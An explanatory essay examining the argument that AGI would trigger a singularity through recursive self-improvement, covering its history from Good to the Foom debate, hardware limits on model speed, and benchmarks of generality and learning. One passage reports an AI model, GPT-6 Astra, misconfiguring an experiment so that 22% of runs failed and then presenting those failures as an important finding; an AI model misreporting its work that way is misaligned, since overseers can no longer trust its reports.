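# Would AGI be faster and more general than today's language models, and what would a singularity without human programmers require?

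## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

Recursive self-improvement is a hypothetical loop in which an AI system does the research that produces a better AI system, which then does better research. Many writers call the expected result an intelligence explosion or a singularity. The idea goes back to the late 1950s, when no machine could help design its successor. Today language models write code and run experiments inside the companies that develop them. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues interpret the letter as claiming that these companies are close to fully automating AI research and development (*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, 2026).

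One argument for a coming singularity is that people are the slow part of improving today's models. They write the instructions, correct the mistakes and build the next version. On this view, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not need them and would improve itself at machine speed.

### What a language model is and how a new one comes about

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Given a run of tokens, it computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. A prompt is the text a person supplies at the start, such as a question or an instruction. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it takes many steps towards a goal between human instructions. To fix a bug, an agent may open the files, edit them, run the tests, process any error messages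 and edit again.

To build a new model, researchers propose changes to the design, the data or the training method and try them on small models first. The changes that work go into a large training run, which adjusts the model's weights, billions of internal numbers, until it predicts text well. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions. For mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, this training also strengthens the patterns of text that led to correct answers. Developers then test the model and fix the problems they find.

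A finished model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it does not improve simply by running. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. For present systems, the most sensible answer is the whole development process, in which one model helps make another.

AGI means a system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as a typical person. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines a further stage, "artificial superintelligence", as a system more capable than large organizations of people. Both definitions set a minimum for what the system can do, but not for how fast it does it.

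### The argument in five steps

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows:

1. An AGI would think faster than today's language models.
2. It would also be more general, able to handle kinds of work that today's models cannot.
3. Being faster and more general, it would need nobody to prompt it, check its work and send it back for another try.
4. The time of human programmers is what limits AI progress now.
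5. Removing the programmers would therefore set off runaway improvement.

Even if AGI is fast and versatile, it may not be able to work without people, because it may still make mistakes that someone else has to catch. And even if every claim up to and including the one about programmer time is true, runaway improvement does not follow.

Suppose a company takes twelve months to develop each new model, and six of those months are programmers' work. If an AI did that work instantly, each new model would still take six months of experiments, training and testing. Progress would double in speed once and then stay at that pace, because nothing in these assumptions shortens the remaining six months. For progress to run away, each model would have to shorten the time needed to develop the next, for example from six months to three and then to one and a half, which means also shortening the experiments,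 training and testing.

Lambert (2026), a language-model researcher, sets out three conditions for the self-improvement loop in *Lossy self-improvement*: it must be closed, each round must yield a bigger improvement than the last, and it must keep running without losing efficiency. Removing people would at best meet the first condition. Lambert expects enough friction in the other two that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

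Software has removed a large block of programmer time before. Researchers once worked out by hand the gradients of each new type of neural network, the formulas that determine how training should adjust the weights, which was slow and easy to get wrong. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Eric Drexler recounts how Theano and later software took over this work and opened a specialized practice to many more people. Drexler credits the deep learning boom to this change together with massive datasets and graphics chips. The gain depended on all three, and the software did not go on to invent better software for computing gradients.

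### Two clocks

Part of the argument's appeal comes from confusing two measures of speed. Thinking speed is how fast one copy of a model reasons, measured in tokens per second or relative to a person doing the same reasoning. Development time is the calendar time it takes to get from one AI system to a better one.

An architect may need one week to draw the plans for a house that takes forty weeks to finish. The other thirty-nine weeks go to permits, groundwork, letting concrete set and waiting for a roofer. If the architect drew a hundred times faster, the house would be finished less than a week sooner.

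Faster thinking may do little to speed up AI development if most of the time goes to training runs and experiments. A company can also shorten development time without faster thinking, by running more copies of a model in parallel or finding a better idea. The argument starts with an AGI that thinks faster and ends with runaway improvement, so it needs a step that connects thinking speed to development speed.

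### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

"Runaway" is also ambiguous. It can mean exponential growth, in which a quantity y grows at a constant percentage rate (dy/dt = k·y). The quantity becomes enormous, but it is still finite on any date.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity rises. The simplest case is dy/dt = k·y². Starting from y₀, the solution is y = y₀/(1 − k·y₀·t). The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(k·y₀), where y becomes infinite, and this is a singularity in the strict sense. Suppose each model from the company above is twice as good as the last. If a new one arrives every six months, growth is exponential. If the first takes six months, the next three, the next one and a half, and so on, infinitely many models arrive within a year.

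In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing exponentially at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and one that doubles every two years would take twenty. In a hyperbolic model he takes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

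Growth can be very fast without being a mathematical singularity. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which combines better chips, more spending on chips and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate it would increase ten-billion-fold in ten years, but this would still be ordinary exponential growth. They also note that people now use "singularity" for any rapid takeoff of AI, even one without a mathematical singularity. This looser usage is harmless as long as nobody uses it to imply the more dramatic claims of the strict one.

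Nothing physical reaches infinity, so a hyperbolic curve can describe growth for only a limited time. Thorstad uses the example of world population, which grew exponentially or even faster for much of the twentieth century. A well-known 1960 paper extrapolated a hyperbolic curve to an infinite population in 2026. Current projections show the population levelling off at around 11 billion in 2100. Accelerating growth is therefore weak evidence that the acceleration will last, and anyone who forecasts a singularity needs a separate reason to expect it to.

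### From Good to the Foom debate

The British mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, told an IBM audience in 1959 that once a machine is good enough, it can start designing a better one, and an "explosion" will follow (*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*). *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) contains the famous version of the idea. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Good argued that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

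Good's deduction is short because he defines the machine as one that outdoes everyone at everything. Such a machine needs no programmers, so he never had to argue that it would manage alone. He also gave no rate of improvement. If each better machine took thirty years to design and build, his premises would all hold, but progress would be too slow to call an explosion. He thought a machine that met his definition would more likely than not be built before the year 2000.

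In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of machine learning, started from the observation that the price of computing halved about every four years. He assumed that this pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. If artificial scientists doubled the size of the community, the price would halve in two years. The same money would then buy more artificial scientists, which would shorten the halving time again.

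His two equations are dc/dt = R·x and d(ln x)/dt = A·c, where c is the size of the research community, with the human one counted as 1; x is the computing power that a dollar buys; R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers; and A is set so that humans alone produce the four-year halving. Together they give dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2. The c² term makes the growth hyperbolic, so c reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive R. If a year's spending would buy artificial researchers equal to a tenth of the human community at starting prices, this takes about 11 years. With ten times that budget, it takes between four and five years.

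Solomonoff expected growth of at least a hundredfold, not the infinite growth his equations predict. He wrote that such infinities usually mean the equations are breaking down. The weak point is the assumption that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate at which computing improves, with no allowance for ideas getting harder to find or for the time it takes to build and test new hardware. His machines outperform people because there are so many of them, and the equations don't require any one machine to think faster than a person.

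The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made "the Singularity" a common name for the event. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used the term for the point at which superhuman intelligence takes over progress and existing models of the future stop working. This definition is a claim about prediction, and Vinge also described the change as an "exponential" runaway. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

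Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence that the five-step argument tends to blur. He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind running at a higher clock speed, and "strong superhumanity" for something more than that. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of dog life, run very fast, would add up to one human insight. He also described a scenario in which people could not automate the design of ever more complex systems, so hardware progress would level off and the runaway would never start.

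Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, focused on the loop itself in a series of blog posts in 2008. In one of them, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he compared two investors. One buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays each year, so an income of $100,000 becomes $100,500 and stays there. The other reinvests the payments, so the income grows exponentially. A compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) that optimizes its own code resembles the first investor because it gets faster once and then stops improving.

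The same post applies the test to computer chips. Yudkowsky guessed that if Intel's engineers received computers from ten years in the future, chip progress would speed up only slightly, perhaps from a doubling every eighteen months to one every seventeen. Then he imagined the engineers as software running on the chips they design. The first doubling takes eighteen months, the second nine, the third four and a half, and the infinite series takes thirty-six months in total. This is a strict singularity produced by speed alone. But Yudkowsky tied the two clocks together by stipulating that robots, sensors and the surrounding economy speed up along with the minds. He called the scenario unrealistic and thought merely faster researchers were the less interesting half of the problem, the other half being smarter ones.

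He expected an AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking to "either flatline or FOOM", because anything in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. His evidence was human evolution, where constant natural selection produced better and better brains with no visible slowdown. That is a single case, and a search by mutation may be a poor guide to a search by engineers.

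The economist Robin Hanson answered Yudkowsky at length, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchange. Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team produced the mouse and a working hypertext system, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought it got no further because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the feedback loop was too weak, since better tools made the team only slightly better at making tools.

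Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about how fast growth could be than about how concentrated it would be. Hanson accepted that the world economy as a whole might come to grow very quickly, but he doubted that one AI could go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance of that below 1%, and Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

Evidence since then tends to support Hanson's view that progress comes from many small insights. Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many incremental changes and only a minor part to breakthroughs. There is less support for his view that the work is widely spread, since Lambert sees two or three companies consolidating their hold on the best models and on the resources to build the next ones. Such a company could run its own research community of thousands of copies of one model. I doubt, at least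 for now, that this would replace the community Hanson had in mind. Copies of a model share the same training, as Salvaggio points out, and a process that uses its own output as input needs some source of variety.

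## Would an AGI think faster than today's language models?

The argument's first premise is that an AGI would think faster than today's language models. The definition of AGI leaves this open. A language model's speed depends mostly on hardware, and above all on how fast the chips can fetch the model's weights from memory.

### The memory limit

A language model writes one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. To produce a token, the chips do arithmetic with all the weights the model uses for that token, called the active weights. Some models use all their weights for every token, and others use only a small share. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model, has 1.6 trillion weights but uses 49 billion per token, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*. Even 49 billion weights are far too many for the small, fast storage beside a chip's arithmetic units. Most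 AI chips keep the weights in separate memory and have to move them to the arithmetic units again for every token.

This travel time limits the speed. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the limit as T ≈ B/S, where T is the maximum number of tokens per second, B is the memory bandwidth (how much data the memory delivers per second) and S is the size of the weights. For example, chips with a combined bandwidth of 64 terabytes per second can read a model's 200 gigabytes of active weights 64,000/200 = 320 times a second, so one copy of the model writes at most 320 tokens per second. The formula doesn't depend on how capable the model is, so an AGI would have the same limit as a much less capable model of the same size on the same chips.

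Actual speeds are lower. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured small models serving a single user and found that Nvidia's L4, a modest chip, reached about 81% of its peak memory bandwidth, while the much faster H100 reached only 27%. Most of the H100's shortfall came from the time the CPU needs to launch each small calculation, which faster memory does not reduce.

More chips give more combined bandwidth, but chips that share a model have to exchange partial results several times in each of its layers. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculated that each extra chip shortens the time spent reading weights but lengthens the time spent exchanging results, so beyond a certain number, adding chips makes the model slower. In a simplified version of the calculation for H100s, a model with 70 billion weights peaks at 234 tokens per second on 26 chips,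 and a model with GPT-4's reported design peaks at 56 tokens per second on 173 chips.

In *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025), a study from Nvidia's research division, Davies, Crago and colleagues assumed much faster communication between chips and got higher speeds. Their best case for a model with 405 billion weights is 86 tokens per second on 8 chips and 776 on 128. Even with that assumption, sixteen times as many chips give only nine times the speed.

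### Fast copies or many copies

Most of the arithmetic units sit idle while the weights are being loaded from memory. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of a model with 7 billion weights on a single Nvidia A100. Memory bandwidth limits one user to about 145 tokens per second, but the chip has enough arithmetic units for roughly 10,000.

Providers use the idle units by batching. The chips read the weights once and apply them to many conversations at the same time, which raises total output at little extra cost. But each conversation slows down, because the chips also have to read a separate record of every conversation, and with enough users the arithmetic becomes the limit.

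Davies and colleagues show that the same hardware can run one fast copy of a model or thousands of slow ones. Their 128 chips can give one user of the 405-billion-weight model 776 tokens per second. If the operator adds short conversations until the memory is full, the total rises to about 337,000 tokens per second, but each user gets only 28.

A company with an AGI could also make some copies faster by running fewer of them. Whether fewer, faster copies would help research more is a separate question. Companies already sell speed in this way or similar ones. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, normally writes 52.8 tokens per second and has a fast mode that runs at about 2.5 times the standard speed, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

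### Ways to raise the limit

Speculative decoding lets a large model produce several tokens each time it reads its weights. A small, quick model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, since it doesn't have to generate each one before processing the next. If the large model assigns a drafted token at least as high a probability as the small model did, the system keeps it. Otherwise, the system keeps it with a probability equal to the large model's estimate divided by the small model's. At the first rejection, the system draws a corrected token and drops the rest of the draft. This rule guarantees that the text has exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone.

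If each drafted token has a chance a of passing and the draft is g tokens long, one pass yields (1 − a^g)/(1 − a) tokens on average, or about 3.4 for five tokens and an 80% chance. Drafting also takes time, and Erdil estimates that the method roughly doubles the speed of a 405-billion-weight model, from 35 to 71 tokens per second, at a similar cost per token. The gain depends on how often the small model guesses right, so it should be smaller for the original or difficult reasoning an AI researcher would do.

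A smaller model is faster because the hardware has fewer weights to read from memory for each token. Developers often make one by distillation, training it to reproduce the outputs of a larger model. The smaller model keeps much of the larger model's ability on common tasks but usually loses some on hard ones.

Specialised chips address the memory problem. Cerebras makes a single processor from an entire silicon wafer, which manufacturers normally cut into many chips. It spreads 44 gigabytes of fast memory among 900,000 small cores, so the weights travel only a very short distance. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model runs on these wafers at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed. Cerebras (2026) states that the weights, precision and reasoning settings are identical to those of the standard version, so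 the extra speed did not make the model more general.

Whole tasks sped up less than writing did. In Cerebras' own tests, the fast version completed a sample of professional tasks 5.6 times faster and a set of difficult exam questions 6.9 times faster. If writing was 14 times faster and everything else took as long as before, about 12% of the original time on the professional tasks would have gone to something other than writing, such as running tools, which would be enough to cut the speedup by more than half.

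The wafers also show that memory is not the only limit. Their bandwidth is 21 petabytes per second, enough to read 200 gigabytes of weights about 100,000 times a second. OpenAI does not publish the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, but at 750 tokens per second it probably spends most of its time on other steps, such as passing results from layer to layer. Davies and colleagues expect hardware designs can reach more than 2,000 tokens per second per user. For 10,000 or more, they think developers will need smaller models, shorter contexts (the text a model takes into account) or new algorithms.

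One such algorithm is diffusion, which starts with a rough version of a whole block of text and refines all of it together, instead of writing one token at a time. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma uses this method to generate up to 1,000 tokens per second on ordinary Nvidia chips, according to *Google's New AI Model Hits 1,000 Tokens Per Second On Nvidia GPUs* (2026).

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that this will work for every kind of thinking. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, use Sudoku as an example. A solver can fill in many squares of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard one each square depends on others, so working on many at once helps little. They prove that a diffusion model built on a network of fixed depth cannot solve the general form of problems whose steps depend on each other, no matter how many rounds of refinement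 it gets. The proof relies on the widely held but unproven assumption in complexity theory that some problems a computer can solve efficiently are of this kind. It also concerns the hardest cases, so a parallel method may still handle most cases in practice.

### Measured speeds, and how they compare with people

The table gives speeds for some leading models and some of the fastest services. The figures for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Carbon and Celeris-1 come from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* in early November 2026. The ranges cover different settings for how long the model reasons. The speed of Kimi K2.6 comes from VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026), and the speed of gpt-oss-120B, a much smaller model, comes from SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI’s new open-model* (2025). The human figures are typical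 rates in English, converted at three quarters of a word per token.

| | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| A person speaking, 150 words a minute | about 3 |
| A person reading silently, 240 words a minute | about 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50–67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77–94 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 89–99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,581 |
| gpt-oss-120B on Cerebras | about 3,000 |

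The three leading models write 15 to 30 times faster than a person talks. This overstates their lead in thinking speed, because people can think faster than they can talk. It understates their lead in reading, because a model processes the tokens of a prompt in parallel and so reads much faster than it writes. A model can read a report in seconds that would take a person an hour.

Estimates of human thinking speed vary widely. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people make decisions and act on them at about 10 bits per second, in activities from typing to solving Rubik's cubes. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so this would be two or three tokens per second. In 1990, the psychologist Rodney Korba had people solve word problems silently and then spell out their reasoning in full. He concluded that inner speech is so condensed that it runs at the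 equivalent of more than 4,000 words a minute, or about 90 tokens per second. The leading models think tens of times faster than people by the first estimate and at about the same speed by the second.

Token speed is not even reliable for comparing today's models with each other, because they need different numbers of tokens for the same task. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, writes 156 to 235 tokens per second, about twice as many as Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis' *Anthropic* page also lists the time each model takes per task on its Intelligence Index, a combined score from tests of coding, science and office work. With its longest reasoning, Haiku scores 36 and takes 14.8 minutes per task, almost five times as long as the 3.1 minutes Opus takes to score 35 with its shortest reasoning.

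A model may also write most of its text as hidden reasoning before it answers. When Opus 5.5 reasoned for as long as it could, the first word of its answer took more than ten minutes to appear in the leaderboard's test, and the answer itself then took about five seconds. The most meaningful comparison with a person would be how long each takes to solve the same problem equally well, and the result would differ for each kind of problem.

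### A million times faster than neurons?

A popular argument, which doesn't use these measurements, is that AI should think at least a million times faster than people because chips switch billions of times a second and neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second. In one scenario in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), AI systems change their own code as fast as the hardware allows, up to thousands of times an hour, and several generations of AI pass within minutes.

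A chip's switching speed overstates how fast a model thinks, because the model needs many cycles to produce each token. At 100 tokens per second, a token takes ten milliseconds. In that time, a chip running at two billion cycles per second goes through 20 million cycles, and a neuron firing 200 times a second fires twice. The chip's millionfold advantage disappears because the model uses all those cycles to produce about three quarters of a word.

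It disappears because each token takes so many operations. Each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with 200 billion active weights needs about 400 billion operations per token. Fetching the weights takes additional time. A brain is slow at each step, but its tens of billions of neurons can all work at once. It also stores the strength of each connection at the connection itself, so it never has to fetch it. The Cerebras wafer gets some of this advantage by placing memory beside the cores.

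To generate language a million times faster than people speak, a model would have to produce more than three million tokens per second. In the example with 200 gigabytes of weights, this would require about 10,000 times the bandwidth. It is also hundreds of times faster than 10,000 tokens per second, a speed that Davies and colleagues expect to require new algorithms.

The speed of nerve signals limits brains but not machines, so there is no reason to think human speed is near a ceiling for artificial minds. However, the neuron comparison doesn't show how close a given machine will get to the speed of its parts.

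In his 2014 book on superintelligence, Nick Bostrom describes a "speed superintelligence" as a mind that can do everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. This is close to what Vinge called weak superhumanity. Bostrom's main example is a detailed simulation of a human brain on fast hardware. If it ran ten thousand times faster than the original brain, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, but it would still have to wait for experiments and anything else outside the computer.

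The example assumes a mind with human abilities and hardware fast enough to speed it up. Genewein and colleagues likewise tie the advantages of digital intelligence to computing power, which they expect to keep growing. This is a good reason to think that an AGI could become a speed superintelligence with fast enough hardware, but it does not follow that an AGI would be one from the start.

### Does greater capability bring speed?

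More capable models have often been larger, and larger models are slower. Erdil derives a rule of thumb that the shortest possible time per token grows with the square root of the number of weights, so a model four times as large runs at half the speed. Google's PaLM models fit the rule well, with the 8, 62 and 540 billion weight versions needing at least 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. The rule applies to models that use all their weights for every token. Models like DeepSeek-V4-Pro use only some of them, so they slow down less with size than the rule predicts.

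Capable models also reason for longer. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scores 54 on the Intelligence Index with its shortest reasoning and 65 with its longest, while the time per task rises from 5.5 to 41.8 minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning helps because a language model performs a fixed number of steps for each token, so it needs many tokens to solve a problem with a long chain of dependent steps. An AGI built along the same lines would also need many tokens for such problems, and people would presumably give it the hardest ones.

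Some recent models generate text more slowly than the ones they replaced. Artificial Analysis measured 158 tokens per second for o3, which OpenAI released in 2025, and 50 to 67 for the far more capable GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ran at 139, compared with 89 to 99 for Gemini 4 Carbon. These differences may partly reflect how many users each company serves on each chip.

But some better models are also faster. Opus 5.5 writes about one and a half times as fast as Opus 5 and scores 59 on the index at its highest setting, compared with 44 for Opus 5. According to a Google slide described by the software developer Simon Willison, Gemini 4 Neon is faster and slightly better than Carbon. The clearest example is Fable 5.2. With its shortest reasoning, it beats the best score of the previous version, Fable 5.1, and takes 5.5 minutes per task instead of 19.2. A better model can waste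 less effort on wrong approaches, which is the best reason to expect an AGI to be faster at some tasks. But better models are not always faster, since Anthropic also offers the setting that takes 41.8 minutes.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms together cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. But a lower cost does not necessarily make a model faster. Erdil calculated the top speed of one 70-billion-weight model on three successive generations of Nvidia data-centre chips and got 105, 132 and 152 tokens per second, a total rise of only 45%. Operators can also spend the savings on more copies, longer reasoning or larger models. Genewein and colleagues warn that more advanced AIs may need much more computing power.

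Customers could spend more on speed than they have so far. Most have had little reason to pay for 750 tokens per second when a person has to read the result. A company whose AI agents work mainly for each other would have more reason, and Cerebras' wafers are evidence that it could buy a large speedup. The same hardware would speed up a model well short of AGI by about as much, so it would not widen the speed gap between the two.

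Generality therefore does not bring speed by itself. If the first AGI resembles today's leading models, it would probably start out at about their speed, which is already faster than people at many tasks. It might later help design faster chips or invent better ways of producing text. That extra speed would be a result of successful self-improvement, whereas in the five-step argument speed comes first, as a reason to expect self-improvement to succeed.

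## Would an AGI be more general than today's language models?

An AGI would be more general than today's language models by definition, since a model that already did most cognitive tasks as well as a typical person would itself be an AGI. Today's models may still lack the ability to do a wider range of tasks, to retain what they learn from experience, or to cope with situations unlike their training data.

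### How general is general enough?

Genewein and colleagues set the bar for AGI at the ability of the median person. They specify a single person living today because people can do more with better tools and textbooks. In the extreme case, people could solve any problem by building a superintelligence and asking it.

An AGI only has to match the median person, who cannot do AI research, so a system could be an AGI without being able to improve itself. Genewein and colleagues nevertheless expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are. These models fall short of AGI because of their weakest abilities. If a developer raises those to the level of a median person without losing the others, the system will be average at some tasks and far better than any person at others.

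To ground the idea of generality, the DeepMind report uses a measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. It defines the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every task μ that a computer could simulate. V is the reward the agent can expect on the task, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Simple tasks therefore count for more. A task with a 10-bit description has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million.

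Nobody can calculate the score, because no general method can find the shortest program for every task, but it is useful as a concept. It makes generality a continuum with no natural point at which a system becomes "general", so any threshold for AGI is a choice. Because the score combines performance on all tasks into one number, two agents with the same score could be good at very different things.

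### Breadth of tasks

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced a collection of hard questions from many academic fields. The best model at the time scored 8% on the full set. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on the exam with tools. By this measure, the best models already know far more subjects than any one person.

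The same announcement reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the best in its comparison. Cognition, which makes coding agents, designed this test to grade code changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them, a stricter standard than whether the code runs.

Different models also have different strengths. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a similar profile. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including law, biology and chip design, and GPT-6.2 Astra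 came first overall despite being weak at software engineering.

All of these tests may overstate how well models do real work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models for the test. They gave models some of Epoch's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as they would an employee's. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A person who handed in work of that quality would have had to revise it.

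The models were better at clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than at tasks that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Epoch did drop one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November follow-up in which none of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the employee standard.

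The business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an AGI. He defines an AGI as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer, which is a higher bar than DeepMind's. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking the model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It researched 35 major works and built a website that Mollick thought would have taken people months. But its first version was accurate and joyless, and its second was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but had not found any of them itself.

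A more general model would therefore have better judgment in fields where no test can reveal its mistakes. This matters for self-improvement because an AI researcher that misreads a broken experiment can waste many later ones.

### Learning from experience

A new employee keeps getting better at the job for months, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works. It learns on the job mainly by adding text to its context window, the text it can consider at one time. An agent can also save notes to a file and read them in a later session. If it discovers that a program's tests fail unless a database is running, it can write this down and start the database before running the tests next week.

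Notes take effect immediately, people can read and correct them, and any number of copies of the agent can use them. But they take up space in the context window, and the agent has to recognise what is worth recording. They are also a poor way to pass on skills that are hard to put into words. In a 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared the method to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written instructions to the next one, who has never played.

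Changing the weights alters how the model processes everything, so in principle it can build that kind of skill. But the same weights store many abilities, so learning a new one can damage the others. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network to add one to other numbers and then trained it to add two. As it learned the second skill, it quickly lost the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce it by mixing old training data with new, but this makes learning slow and expensive, unlike the way a person picks up a skill at work.

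Learning of this kind is called continual learning when it goes on indefinitely without destroying earlier abilities. Some systems already change their weights during use, a method called test-time training. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and sorts the ways a system can improve after release by how long the improvement lasts. A corrected answer lasts only until the task ends, test-time changes to the weights last for a session, and changes to an agent's notes, tools and instructions can accumulate indefinitely. In current practice, the longest-lasting improvements made during use are therefore outside the model.

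An AI that could learn continually would have an advantage no person has, because identical copies of it could pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights, as Genewein and colleagues note. If a thousand copies each worked in a different laboratory, all of them would learn from every experiment.

### Unfamiliar situations

The AI researcher François Chollet argues that knowledge and skill are the wrong measures of intelligence, because a system can get them from its training data. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills on unknown tasks. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests based on Chollet's work, uses this definition.

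The foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player must learn what each action does, work out the goal and reach it. Humans can solve all the games, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with humans. The best models scored below 1% at release, and Chollet said any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor.

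ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In one common failure, a model understood what a single action did but drew the wrong conclusion from it about how the whole game worked. OpenAI's best score then rose from 7.78% in July to 99.95% in September and 100% in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page.

Part of this increase came from giving the models better memory. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other setup, it also keeps its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. The weights are the same in both. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game with these features, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

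The table compares the two setups. The GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the others come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Fable 5.2's higher score is from the ARC Prize results page.

| | Own notes only | With retained reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
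| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6 Astra with retained reasoning needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need much more exploration than people even after they could solve the games.

Notes alone can also help a model a great deal. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran a compressed open model on a single graphics card and had it record confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games.

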